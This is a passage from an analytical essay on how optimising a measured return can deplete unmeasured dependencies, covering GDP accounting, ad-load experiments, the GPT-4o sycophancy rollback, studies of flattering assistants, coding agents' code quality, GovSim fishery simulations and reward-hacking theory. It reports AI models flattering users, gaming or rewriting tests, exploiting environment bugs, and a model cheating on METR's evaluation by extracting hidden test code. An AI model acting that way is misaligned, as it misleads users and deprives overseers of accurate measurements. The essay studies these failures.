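Economists who defend GDP can say that it does what its designers intended, which is to measure production. A government that wants to know whether a recession has begun needs a gross figure quickly. Simon Kuznets, one of the founders of national income accounting, warned that national income is a poor measure of a nation's welfare. On this view the fault lies with people who use GDP as a goal. The expert group largely agrees, and proposes to keep GDP and publish other figures beside it. But this defence doesn't cover the net figure already in the old accounts, which subtracted the wear on a chainsaw but not the loss of the forest. Repetto is right that this was inconsistent by the accountants' own definition of income, which is what someone can consume without having less to consume later.

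It is harder to tell how far governments pursue GDP. IISD's *Comprehensive Wealth Report* (2024), from a Canadian institute that promotes wealth accounting, describes GDP growth as the main standard by which people have judged policy for decades. The expert group adds that GDP is built into legislation and international lending rules. Both advocate other measures, and neither shows that a government chose a particular policy because it would raise GDP. Governments also care about jobs, prices and elections.

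In Indonesia, companies felled trees because timber was profitable, and they would presumably have done so even if nobody had calculated GDP. The government's mistake was to charge them so little. The national accounts probably did more to hide the loss than to cause it. In the Philippines, Repetto estimates that forests, soils and coastal fisheries lost value equal to 4.5% of GDP a year in the twelve years before the debt crisis of the 1980s. Foreign borrowing averaged 4% of GDP and attracted far more attention, because someone was measuring it. Better accounts would help most in cases like this, where a government would have acted on the information.

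Accounts that include natural wealth still need prices, and prices for nature are unreliable. In the Indonesian timber account, higher timber prices raised the value of the standing forest from $439 billion to $946 billion during 1979, even though the forest lost 59 million cubic metres that year. Some things have no usable price, which is why LPEM leaves the climate system out of its wealth index. Repetto accepts that highly speculative values don't belong in official accounts and suggests starting with timber, minerals and land, which people buy and sell. The usual argument for rough estimates is that omitting a resource values it at zero, and an estimate may well be closer to the true value. This is convincing for timber, but less so for wild species, where the estimates rest on long chains of doubtful assumptions.

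Prices that are correct for small changes in natural wealth can be misleading for large ones. Adding up wealth in money treats a dollar of machines as a replacement for a dollar of forest. That may be reasonable for the next hectare but not for the last, if the forest also maintains the soil and rainfall that farms need. The expert group calls the danger a "sustainability mirage", in which growing human or produced capital masks ecological decline. UNEP's global figures are consistent with such a mirage, but also with investment having made up for the loss. Money totals can't distinguish the two, because they don't measure how much worse off people would be without the lost nature. This is a good reason to report physical quantities, such as hectares and tonnes, alongside the money.

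The expert group's dashboard has 31 indicators, but each is itself a proxy. For human capital, the group uses years of life lost to early death and the share of young people who are not in work, education or training. A government could lower that share by enrolling those young people in courses that teach very little.

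## Machine-learning systems judged on immediate results

People still argue about the collapse of the northern cod partly because nobody could rerun the same years with lower quotas. Companies that run websites and software can come close to such a comparison by giving a change to one random group of users and withholding it from another. But most of these tests last days or weeks, and companies usually compare immediate results, such as clicks or approval. These results omit the habit, relationship or body of code behind them, and it takes some care to find out whether that is declining.

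### Advertising and learned inattention

A search engine earns money when users click on ads. Its daily revenue doesn't measure how willing people are to look at ads, although every later click depends on this. People who have clicked on useful ads tend to keep clicking, while those who keep seeing useless ones stop looking at that part of the page, a habit researchers call ads blindness.

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, write revenue as a product of four numbers:

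revenue = visits × ads per visit × clicks per ad × price per click

A company can raise the second number whenever it likes. The other three may then fall, at once or over several months, because users visit less often, learn to ignore the ads, or become so unresponsive that advertisers will pay less for them. Suppose a site goes from two ads per visit to three, and each click pays $1:

| | Ads per visit | Clicks per ad | Revenue from 1,000 visits |
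|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 5% | $100 |
| First weeks after it | 3 | 4% | $120 |
| Once users have adjusted | 3 | 3.2% | $96 |

The click rate falls to 4% immediately, because the third ad is less relevant than the other two, and then to 3.2% as users lose interest. A two-week test would show a gain of 20%, but the lasting effect is a loss of 4%.

Running the test for longer is not enough, because over three months the season, the advertisers and other parts of the page change, and all of these can alter the immediate effect of a third ad. The learned effect is usually much smaller than these shifts, so it can't be distinguished from them. Researchers at Google tried to correct for the shifts with statistical models and found this basically impossible. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang changed the experiment instead.

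Their simpler design adds a final period in which everyone sees the same page. One group sees three ads for several months while another sees two, and then both groups see two. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what the users learned earlier. In the example, the first group might now click on 4% of ads and the second on 5%. However, the researchers get no answer until the long test ends.

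Their other design produces results while the test is running. Each day the researchers draw a new random sample from a large pool of browsers that normally show two ads, and show it three ads for that day only. The sample and the long-term group see the same page that day, but only the long-term group has had months to get used to it. If the sample clicks on 4% of ads and the long-term group on 3.2%, the months of extra advertising have reduced users' willingness to click by a fifth.

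The researchers' summary, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), describes ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved gradually along an exponential curve to a new level, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. Relevant ads that led to good pages made people click more in later months, and poor ads made them click less. Because Google could measure ad quality immediately, the researchers could build a model that predicted the long-term effect of each change without a three-month wait.

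Google then changed the formula that chooses and orders its ads, so that from 2011 it counted an ad's long-term effect on users as well as its immediate revenue. Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, because the learned effects there were strong. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business, though their summary gives no revenue figure.

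The results may be biased because Google recognised browsers by cookies, small files that users can delete. People who delete them drop out of the long-term group, so those who remain after three months may be unusual. The researchers reply that ad quality predicted the size of the effect, and that there is no obvious reason why it should predict a bias in cookies. This is a good answer, and LinkedIn later avoided the problem by using the same design with members' accounts.

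LinkedIn's results raise a more serious doubt about how far Google's finding applies elsewhere. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads in members' news feeds from three to nine, where the usual gap was six. They assigned about a million members to each fixed gap and drew the daily samples from about 50 million more. Members shown more ads gradually clicked less and brought in less revenue per visit than the daily samples, but this further loss was much smaller than the immediate effect, so more ads still brought in more money. Most of the long-term effects were still growing when the researchers reported them at three months, and infrequent visitors changed the most.

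Facebook users seem to be even less sensitive to the number of ads. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,810 Americans who installed a browser extension. The extension hid 82% of the ads for one group, who spent only 6% more time on the site over six weeks. The response was still small after nineteen weeks. The same paper cites a nine-year experiment on Facebook in which the elasticity of time spent with respect to ads was 0.094. If that figure held for large changes, a company that doubled its ads would lose only about 6% of its users' time.

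However, ad revenue depends on users' willingness to click as well as their time on the site, and someone can scroll for just as long but stop noticing the ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also tested replacing each user's ads with the same number of ads meant for other people. Clicks fell sharply, and in the long run active time fell by 13%, although a combined index of engagement fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. This fits Google's finding that ad quality matters a lot. The case against judging ads by immediate revenue is therefore strong for poor ads on a search page, but much weaker for adding a few good ads to a news feed.

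### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that train chat assistants also need a score to optimize. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. One possible signal is whether users liked the answer.

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

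The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That can happen even if nobody decides to care less about honesty, because adding a term to a weighted sum reduces the influence of the others.

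Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial appeared to like the new model. None of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check because it relied largely on the same kind of quick approval as the new reward signal. Fisheries scientists made a similar mistake if they used the fleet's own catch rate to confirm that the fleet was not overfishing.

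OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither that statement nor the later account contains measurements, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the change in the model's behaviour came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from the other updates, which involved memory and fresher data.

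It is also unclear whether the update reduced anything that users' approval depends on, most obviously trust. If people find out that an assistant praises everything, they may stop valuing its praise, and then approval would fall too. The update was in full use for only about three days, which was too short to show whether this would happen.

### Whether flattery costs an assistant its users

Longer and better-controlled studies have since appeared, and they mostly suggest that flattery increases trust.

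In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human answers did so in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher (the paper's chart labels suggest this means percentage points). The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human rate is zero because of this selection, so the result shows that models often excuse bad behaviour, but not how much more often than a typical person would.

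In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people also rated its answers 9% higher in quality.

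A single conversation cannot show whether trust wears out. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, therefore ran a study in which people held twelve conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Some of the 1,364 participants used no AI, and the others talked to a sycophantic model, a neutral one or one that challenged their views. The neutral model matters because comparing only the sycophantic and challenging models could not show whether praise or the absence of criticism made the difference.

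Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic model felt increasingly well understood by it, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported lower satisfaction with their real social lives than users of the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

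These effects are small. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, and they built the conversation topics around questionable decisions, where flattery was likely to matter most. They used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and instructed it to agree with the user. They found no effect on participants' humility about their own opinions or on how well participants felt other people understood them. It is unknown whether the loss of satisfaction would grow or level off over a year.

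Still, if trust were an omitted dependency that flattery used up, one would expect some decline within three weeks, and these figures move the other way. People's judgement of their own behaviour and their contentment with their friends do seem to suffer. An assistant's ratings don't depend on either, so both are omitted attributes, like the seabirds. The harm could raise the return, since someone who finds friends less satisfying may talk to the assistant more, though nobody has shown this. If it does, a company maximising use over ten years would have no more reason to avoid flattery than one maximising it this month. OpenAI's plan to weigh long-term satisfaction would then help only if users eventually noticed the harm.

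The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on a study of 1.5 million conversations by Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude. In rare cases, the conversations undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people rated them positively at first. A rating collected a month later might be more informative, but few people go back to rate an old conversation.

A company can also measure sycophancy directly. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and selected those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, keep to its position and give only deserved praise. According to the results quoted by Willison (2026), the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships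 and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic added training data on giving guidance, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships.

These figures are not comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51%, which comes from posts where the user was in the wrong. Anthropic also judged its own product with its own classifier. But the improvement suggests that training on what people like need not produce sycophancy, as long as somebody measures it and is willing to give up some approval.

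### Coding agents and the code they leave behind

A coding agent is a language model that can read a program's files, edit them and run tests. The usual measure of its work is whether the tests pass or how much code it adds. These measures omit the condition of the codebase (all of the program's source code), which every later change depends on.

Suppose an online shop calculates sales tax in one function. A coding agent adding gift cards copies the calculation into a new file instead of calling that function, then does the same for refunds and subscriptions. All the tests pass each time. When the tax rate changes, someone has to find and update four copies, and if they miss one, customers pay the wrong amount. The agent saved effort on the first three jobs by making this later change harder.

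The largest study of this in real projects, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), compares about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, with similar projects that did not. In the first month the adopters added several times as much code as before, but the gain had mostly disappeared after two months. They also had lasting increases of about 30% in warnings from automatic code checkers and about 40% in code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow.

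A larger program normally has more warnings and more complexity, so these totals don't show that the code became worse for its size. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for the size of the codebase and how each project was already changing. In this model, adopting Cursor had no significant direct effect on warnings, but it raised complexity by 9% beyond what size would explain. The researchers also used the model to examine effects in the opposite direction, and found that projects slow down as warnings and complexity accumulate.

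That slowdown is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. In the same model, Cursor multiplied the amount of code added by 1.84, and complexity would have to triple, or warnings rise fivefold, to cancel that gain. If every doubling of complexity slows a project by the same proportion, a 9% increase would slow it by about 5%, and even the full 40% increase would slow it by only about 17%. So the decline of the code can explain only part of why the early gains vanished so fast. Some developers may have adopted Cursor just as they were about to write a lot of code anyway, or used it heavily while it was new. These possibilities are hard to rule out because nobody assigned the projects at random.

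Tests can also pass on code that a project's maintainers would reject. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review nearly 300 changes written by AI agents. The changes were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems graded automatically by each project's own tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some were badly written, while others broke something the tests did not cover or failed to solve the problem properly. The maintainers also rejected some human-written changes that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its figures for their strictness. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, and METR did not conclude that they were unable to meet the maintainers' standard. The result shows that passing tests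 is an incomplete measure of code quality, but this damages a codebase only if people rely on the tests and stop reviewing changes.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, tested the dependency more directly and found no decline. Some of its 151 participants, nearly all of them professional programmers, added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. Others then developed the resulting code further without AI. They took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whichever kind they inherited. This is better evidence about cause than the Cursor study, because the inherited code was assigned at random. But the experiment covers only one handover, and in the gift-card example the first copy of the tax calculation would hardly have mattered either. The participants who had AI also used it as an assistant, so a programmer saw the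 code before anyone else had to work with it.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks where their earlier decisions affect their later work. Each of its 36 programming problems has a series of checkpoints, 196 in total. At each checkpoint the requirements grow, and the agent must extend the program it has already written. The specification describes what the program should do but leaves its internal structure to the agent.

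None of the 15 agents completed any problem from beginning to end, and the best one passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. The researchers measured two kinds of decline in the code. Verbosity is redundant code, such as the copied tax calculation, and structural erosion is the concentration of complexity in a few parts of the program. Compared with 473 open-source projects in the same language, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. The human projects also declined less often and by smaller amounts over their histories.

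The comparison with human projects is not quite fair. Popular open-source projects have survived for years, often with several people reviewing each change, while the agents had only their own attempts. More importantly, the low pass rate does not show that poor structure caused the failures, since a problem becomes harder at each checkpoint whatever the state of the code. A direct test would be to give some agents a cleaner version of the same program halfway through and see whether they passed more of the remaining checkpoints.

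Telling the agents to write good code reduced verbosity and erosion at the start by up to a third, but the code then got worse at the same rate as before. The instructions may have improved how the agents wrote each piece without giving them a reason to go back and reorganise the program. An agent that only has to meet the present requirements is like the manager in the last year of his contract. It may need to know or guess the next requirement before reorganising seems worthwhile.

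### Language models sharing a fishery

In the cases so far, it is hard to tell whether a system neglects a dependency because of its objective or because it doesn't understand the consequences. A simulation makes this easier, because the rules are simple and the experimenter can tell the agents exactly how much of a resource remains.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a limited resource. In its fishery version, five agents, each a copy of the same language model, share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the agents then discuss what happened. The remaining fish double before the next month, but the lake never holds more than 100 tonnes. A run lasts twelve months unless the stock collapses first. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture for sheep and with water that factories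 pollute.

The agents can safely take half the stock, because the other half will double. From a full lake this means ten tonnes each, which gives every agent 120 tonnes over the year. If each takes eleven tonnes instead, this happens:

| Month | Stock at start | Total catch | Stock left | Stock after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
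| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The fish are gone in the fourth month, and each agent has 39 tonnes. The measured return here is the month's catch, and as in the earlier fishery, it stays level until the stock is nearly gone.

The best of the 2024 models kept the resource alive to the end in fewer than 54% of its runs, and most of the others almost never did. Agents took much more when the researchers removed the discussions between catches.

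The agents' goal explains only part of this. An agent that cares only about its own catch still does better with 120 tonnes than with 39, so selfishness alone is no reason to empty the lake. Sharing the lake does create an open-access problem, but the agents could discuss limits every month, and they needed to hold back only slightly.

Poor arithmetic is also an incomplete explanation. Halving a number is easy, even for small models, and the agents can recover from a small mistake in the first month because they see the stock each time. At 90 tonnes, they could hold it steady by taking nine tonnes each, or return it to 100 by taking eight. Each agent may ask for any amount up to the whole stock, so a group can also empty the lake in the first month, but a catch that large is unlikely to be a mistake in halving 100.

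GovSim's designers concluded that most of the models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of the group's actions. Their evidence includes an experiment in which they added one sentence to the instructions. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the sentence told the agents that if everyone took more than a stated amount, there would be less of the resource the next month. The agents then preserved the resource for much longer, although their goal had not changed. The 2025 study repeated the experiment and found that large models could manage the resource with or without the sentence, but smaller ones failed without it.

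This is good evidence against blaming the goal. But it doesn't show whether foresight or arithmetic helped the agents, because the sentence supplies both the warning and the number. The sentence might also have helped by giving the agents an obvious figure to agree on. Giving some agents only the number and others only the warning would distinguish these explanations better.

In BioBlue, a set of tests that Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose published in 2025, a single model acts repeatedly in very simple settings with no other agents. In one setting it harvests a renewable resource. In others it has to keep one or more quantities near a target, as an animal keeps its temperature steady, or balance several goals. The early experiments used two small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some runs the model succeeded throughout. In others it acted sensibly for a while, then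 began to maximise a single quantity without limit and usually did not recover. This happened mainly when the model had several goals to balance.

A model that has already made the right choice many times could evidently follow the task and do the arithmetic. It had also been given a target, for which too much is as bad as too little, and nobody had told it to maximise one thing. The failure therefore seems to be a tendency that appears over long runs, possibly because the model starts to copy the pattern of its own recent moves, so that a few increases in a row lead to more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the behaviour to a runaway optimiser's, but the comparison describes what the models did and doesn't establish that anything inside them was optimising.

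Researchers still use GovSim, though not always to test whether models can manage a resource. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to study how the relationships assigned to agents affect their cooperation, with teams of three or five and five runs in each condition. The models are GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, none of them newer than spring 2025. Large models already did much better than small ones in the earlier experiments, so the high rate of collapse in 2024 is a poor guide to how the strongest models would manage the lake now.

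## How this failure differs from specification gaming

The agents that emptied the lake in GovSim actually caught the fish they were credited with. An agent that could edit the record of its catch might have scored just as well without catching any. That would be specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of an objective without producing the result it stood for.

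### Side effects and reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) distinguishes reward hacking from side effects, using a cleaning robot as an example. If the designers reward the robot only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, even if this makes it only slightly faster. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to something outside the objective caused by pursuing it. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a real office contains too many such things to list. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

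If the designers instead reward the robot for seeing no messes, it may close its eyes. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes to clean. If they reward it for using bleach, because cleaning an office well usually takes a lot of it, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. In these cases of reward hacking, the robot earns its reward without leaving the office any cleaner, whereas the robot that broke the vase did move the box.

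The decline of a fish stock is a side effect under this definition, because the stock is outside the manager's objective and shrinks as a by-product of fishing. The manager needs the remaining fish for later catches, but the robot will never need the vase to move another box. Side effects therefore include harm to omitted attributes, such as the vase or the seabirds, and harm to omitted dependencies, such as the fish.

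This difference affects how long the failure can last. A manager who depletes the stock will eventually catch less, so the problem shows up in the figures, though perhaps too late, whereas a robot that earns its reward by closing its eyes can continue indefinitely. Amodei and colleagues also describe a case where the error grows. If a website displays its most popular ads in larger type, those ads get more clicks, so the site makes them even larger, and clicks become a steadily worse guide to which ads are useful.

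### Whether the recorded return is real

Unlike specification gaming, where the recorded return is not the intended result, depletion produces a real return but reduces a stock that nobody counts.

In the logistic example, a manager who lands 150 tonnes a year for seven years leaves 31 tonnes of fish in the sea. A second manager who lands 100 tonnes a year but reports 150 collects the same bonus and leaves the stock at 500 tonnes. An inspector who weighs the fish at the quay will detect the second manager's false reports but not the first manager's overfishing. A survey of the stock will reveal the overfishing, but the second manager's waters will look healthy, although an owner who believed his reports might wonder why so many fish were left. A longer contract gives the first manager a reason to spare some fish, but it gives the second more years of bonuses for false reports, unless he expects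 someone to find out.

The two failures can also occur together. A fleet with a quota may land more than the quota allows and report less than it landed. The extra catch depletes the stock, and the false record hides the depletion from whoever sets the next quota.

The same distinction applies to code. The copied sales-tax calculation in the gift-card example still gave the right tax and caused a problem only when the rate changed. If an agent instead alters a test so that a wrong amount passes, the shop charges the wrong tax from the first day. An agent can also game the tests without changing them, by writing code that gives the right answer only for the purchases they include. Every test then passes, but other customers pay the wrong amount. Tests that the agent has never seen would probably expose both tricks, but they would not expose the copied calculation, because that code works.

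Flattery is harder to classify because the answer depends on what a user's approval is meant to measure. If a company collects ratings to learn whether people enjoyed a conversation, the enjoyment is real, and any later loss of trust would be depletion. If the company uses the ratings to judge whether the advice was good, praising a bad plan is gaming even if the user's trust never falls. The evidence for gaming is stronger so far, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of declining trust, and people who preferred flattery were no more likely than others to call the flattering advice the most useful.

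*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides reward hacking into four classes, from mildest to most severe. In the first, a model produces surface features that tend to go with high ratings, such as flattery, long-windedness and needless politeness. In the second, it takes shortcuts, such as inventing reasoning that leads to a correct answer. In the third, it exploits the weaknesses of whoever or whatever judges it. In the fourth, it interferes with its surroundings, for example by rewriting tests. None of these classes describes an agent that gets real results by wearing out what those results depend on.

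Depletion can reasonably be called a kind of gaming, since the owner wanted a lasting income and the manager met the terms of his contract without providing one. Some formal definitions of gaming include it. Keeping the narrower definition is still useful in practice, because more accurate measurement of the same return can expose gaming, while exposing depletion requires measuring something else.

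### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition of the broader kind. They compare policies, which are rules for how an agent acts. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the agent could switch from some policy π to another policy π′ such that

*J*_proxy(π′) > *J*_proxy(π) and *J*_true(π′) < *J*_true(π)

where *J* is the expected total reward. In other words, at least one possible change would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

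Suppose the fishing company's proxy is the catch over a seven-year contract, and the owner cares about the catch over twenty years. If the manager switches from 100 tonnes a year to 150, the proxy rises from 700 tonnes to 1,050, but the twenty-year catch falls from 2,000 tonnes to 1,094. The pair of proxy and true objective is therefore hackable, even if the manager never falsifies anything.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy gives one point for each room cleaned. The table shows two versions of what the rooms are worth to the homeowner.

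| Rooms cleaned | Proxy (1, 1, 1) | True value if rooms are worth (1, 1.5, 2) | True value if rooms are worth (1, 1.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With values of (1, 1.5, 2), any two rooms are worth more than any single room. The proxy is therefore safe even though it ignores the differences between rooms, because a higher proxy score never means a lower true value. With values of (1, 1.5, 3), the kitchen is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, which total 2.5. A robot that switches from the kitchen to the other two rooms raises its proxy score by one but leaves the owner worse off. The proxy becomes hackable once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5.

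Leaving a room out of the proxy can have the same effect. Suppose cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns one point and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns none, although the owner would rather have those two rooms clean. In this example, omitting rooms is safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy counts. Several small omissions can therefore make a proxy hackable even when each would be harmless alone.

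Even an unhackable proxy does not guarantee that the robot will clean the kitchen. If the proxy omits only the kitchen and the robot stops cleaning it, the proxy score stays at 2 while the true value falls from 3 to 2. The definition of unhackability allows this because the proxy score has not risen.

### What the general result assumes

Suppose the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, and the rooms are worth (1, 1.5, 2), the safe case in the table. Cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 2. Always cleaning the attic, and also cleaning the bedroom one day in ten, raises the average proxy score to 1.1 but lowers the average true value to 1.15. So the safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot has more ways to behave.

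This is an instance of Skalse and colleagues' main theorem. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other.

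The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It also requires a set of policies with room for small adjustments in every direction. The theorem still applies when only policies that come close to the highest proxy score are considered, because that set also has such room. It doesn't require anything like the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

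The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. As long as at least two of them lead to different behaviour, some unhackable proxy always exists that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without treating them all as equal. In the fishery, an owner who allowed only 80 or 100 tonnes a year could safely pay for the seven-year catch, because 100 tonnes is also better over twenty years.

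Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however small or unlikely. It is also symmetrical, so it counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. A dishwashing reward would be hackable if a robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead, even though that outcome would be no cause for concern. The theorem shows that nearly every proxy could go wrong under some change of policy, but they note that being hackable is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem is therefore little help in predicting which proxies will go wrong.

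### Experiments with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often agents find such changes in practice. They wrote nine faulty proxies for an Atari game and simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin treatment. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents by the true reward. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the size of the neural networks and, in some cases, the length of training or the precision of the agents' actions and observations.

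More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly once the agents reached a certain capability. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop.

Three of the five harmful proxies covered only part of what mattered. One measured traffic speed only near where a side road joined a highway. Pan and colleagues compare this to a city that monitors its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The epidemic proxy counted public health and the economy but not the political cost of restrictions. Under this proxy, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but people had to accept strict rules when they saw little sign of danger.

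The insulin proxy measured the patient's medical risk and omitted the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the total cost rose even after counting emergency visits at $1,350 each. This is a weak example of harm because the true reward was cost alone, and many patients would pay more for a lower risk.

A fourth harmful proxy replaced commuting time with average speed. Smaller networks let cars join the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the joining cars altogether. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but the average journey took longer because the joining cars were stuck. This is closer to specification gaming, since the designers wanted shorter journeys. A plainer case occurred in the Atari game, where Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting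 as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that left the plane motionless at the start of the level.

Greater capability was not always harmful. Apart from the agents that exploited the bug, larger networks in that game survived longer and earned more of the true reward. Pan and colleagues chose proxies they knew to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. More importantly for depletion, none of the nine clearly omits something that its own score depends on. Public patience might be such a dependency in a real epidemic, because restrictions work only if people follow them, but in the experiment it appears only as a penalty in the true reward. The results are therefore evidence about omitted attributes and gaming, but provide little evidence about what happens to a resource that produces the reward.

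Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. A reward has to compress many human concerns into one score, so it can give the same score to a sound proof and a fabricated one. They argue that a stronger model under more training pressure is more likely to find whichever is easier to produce. Pan and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis.

### When cheating distorts a measurement

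Gaming can also corrupt the figures researchers use to judge a model's capability. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software.

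METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol found a way to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
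|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on another six and fails eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 43% if researchers discard the cheating attempts. None of these figures shows how many of the six tasks it cheated on the model could have solved honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts inflates the score of a model that cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. In Sol's case, it also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

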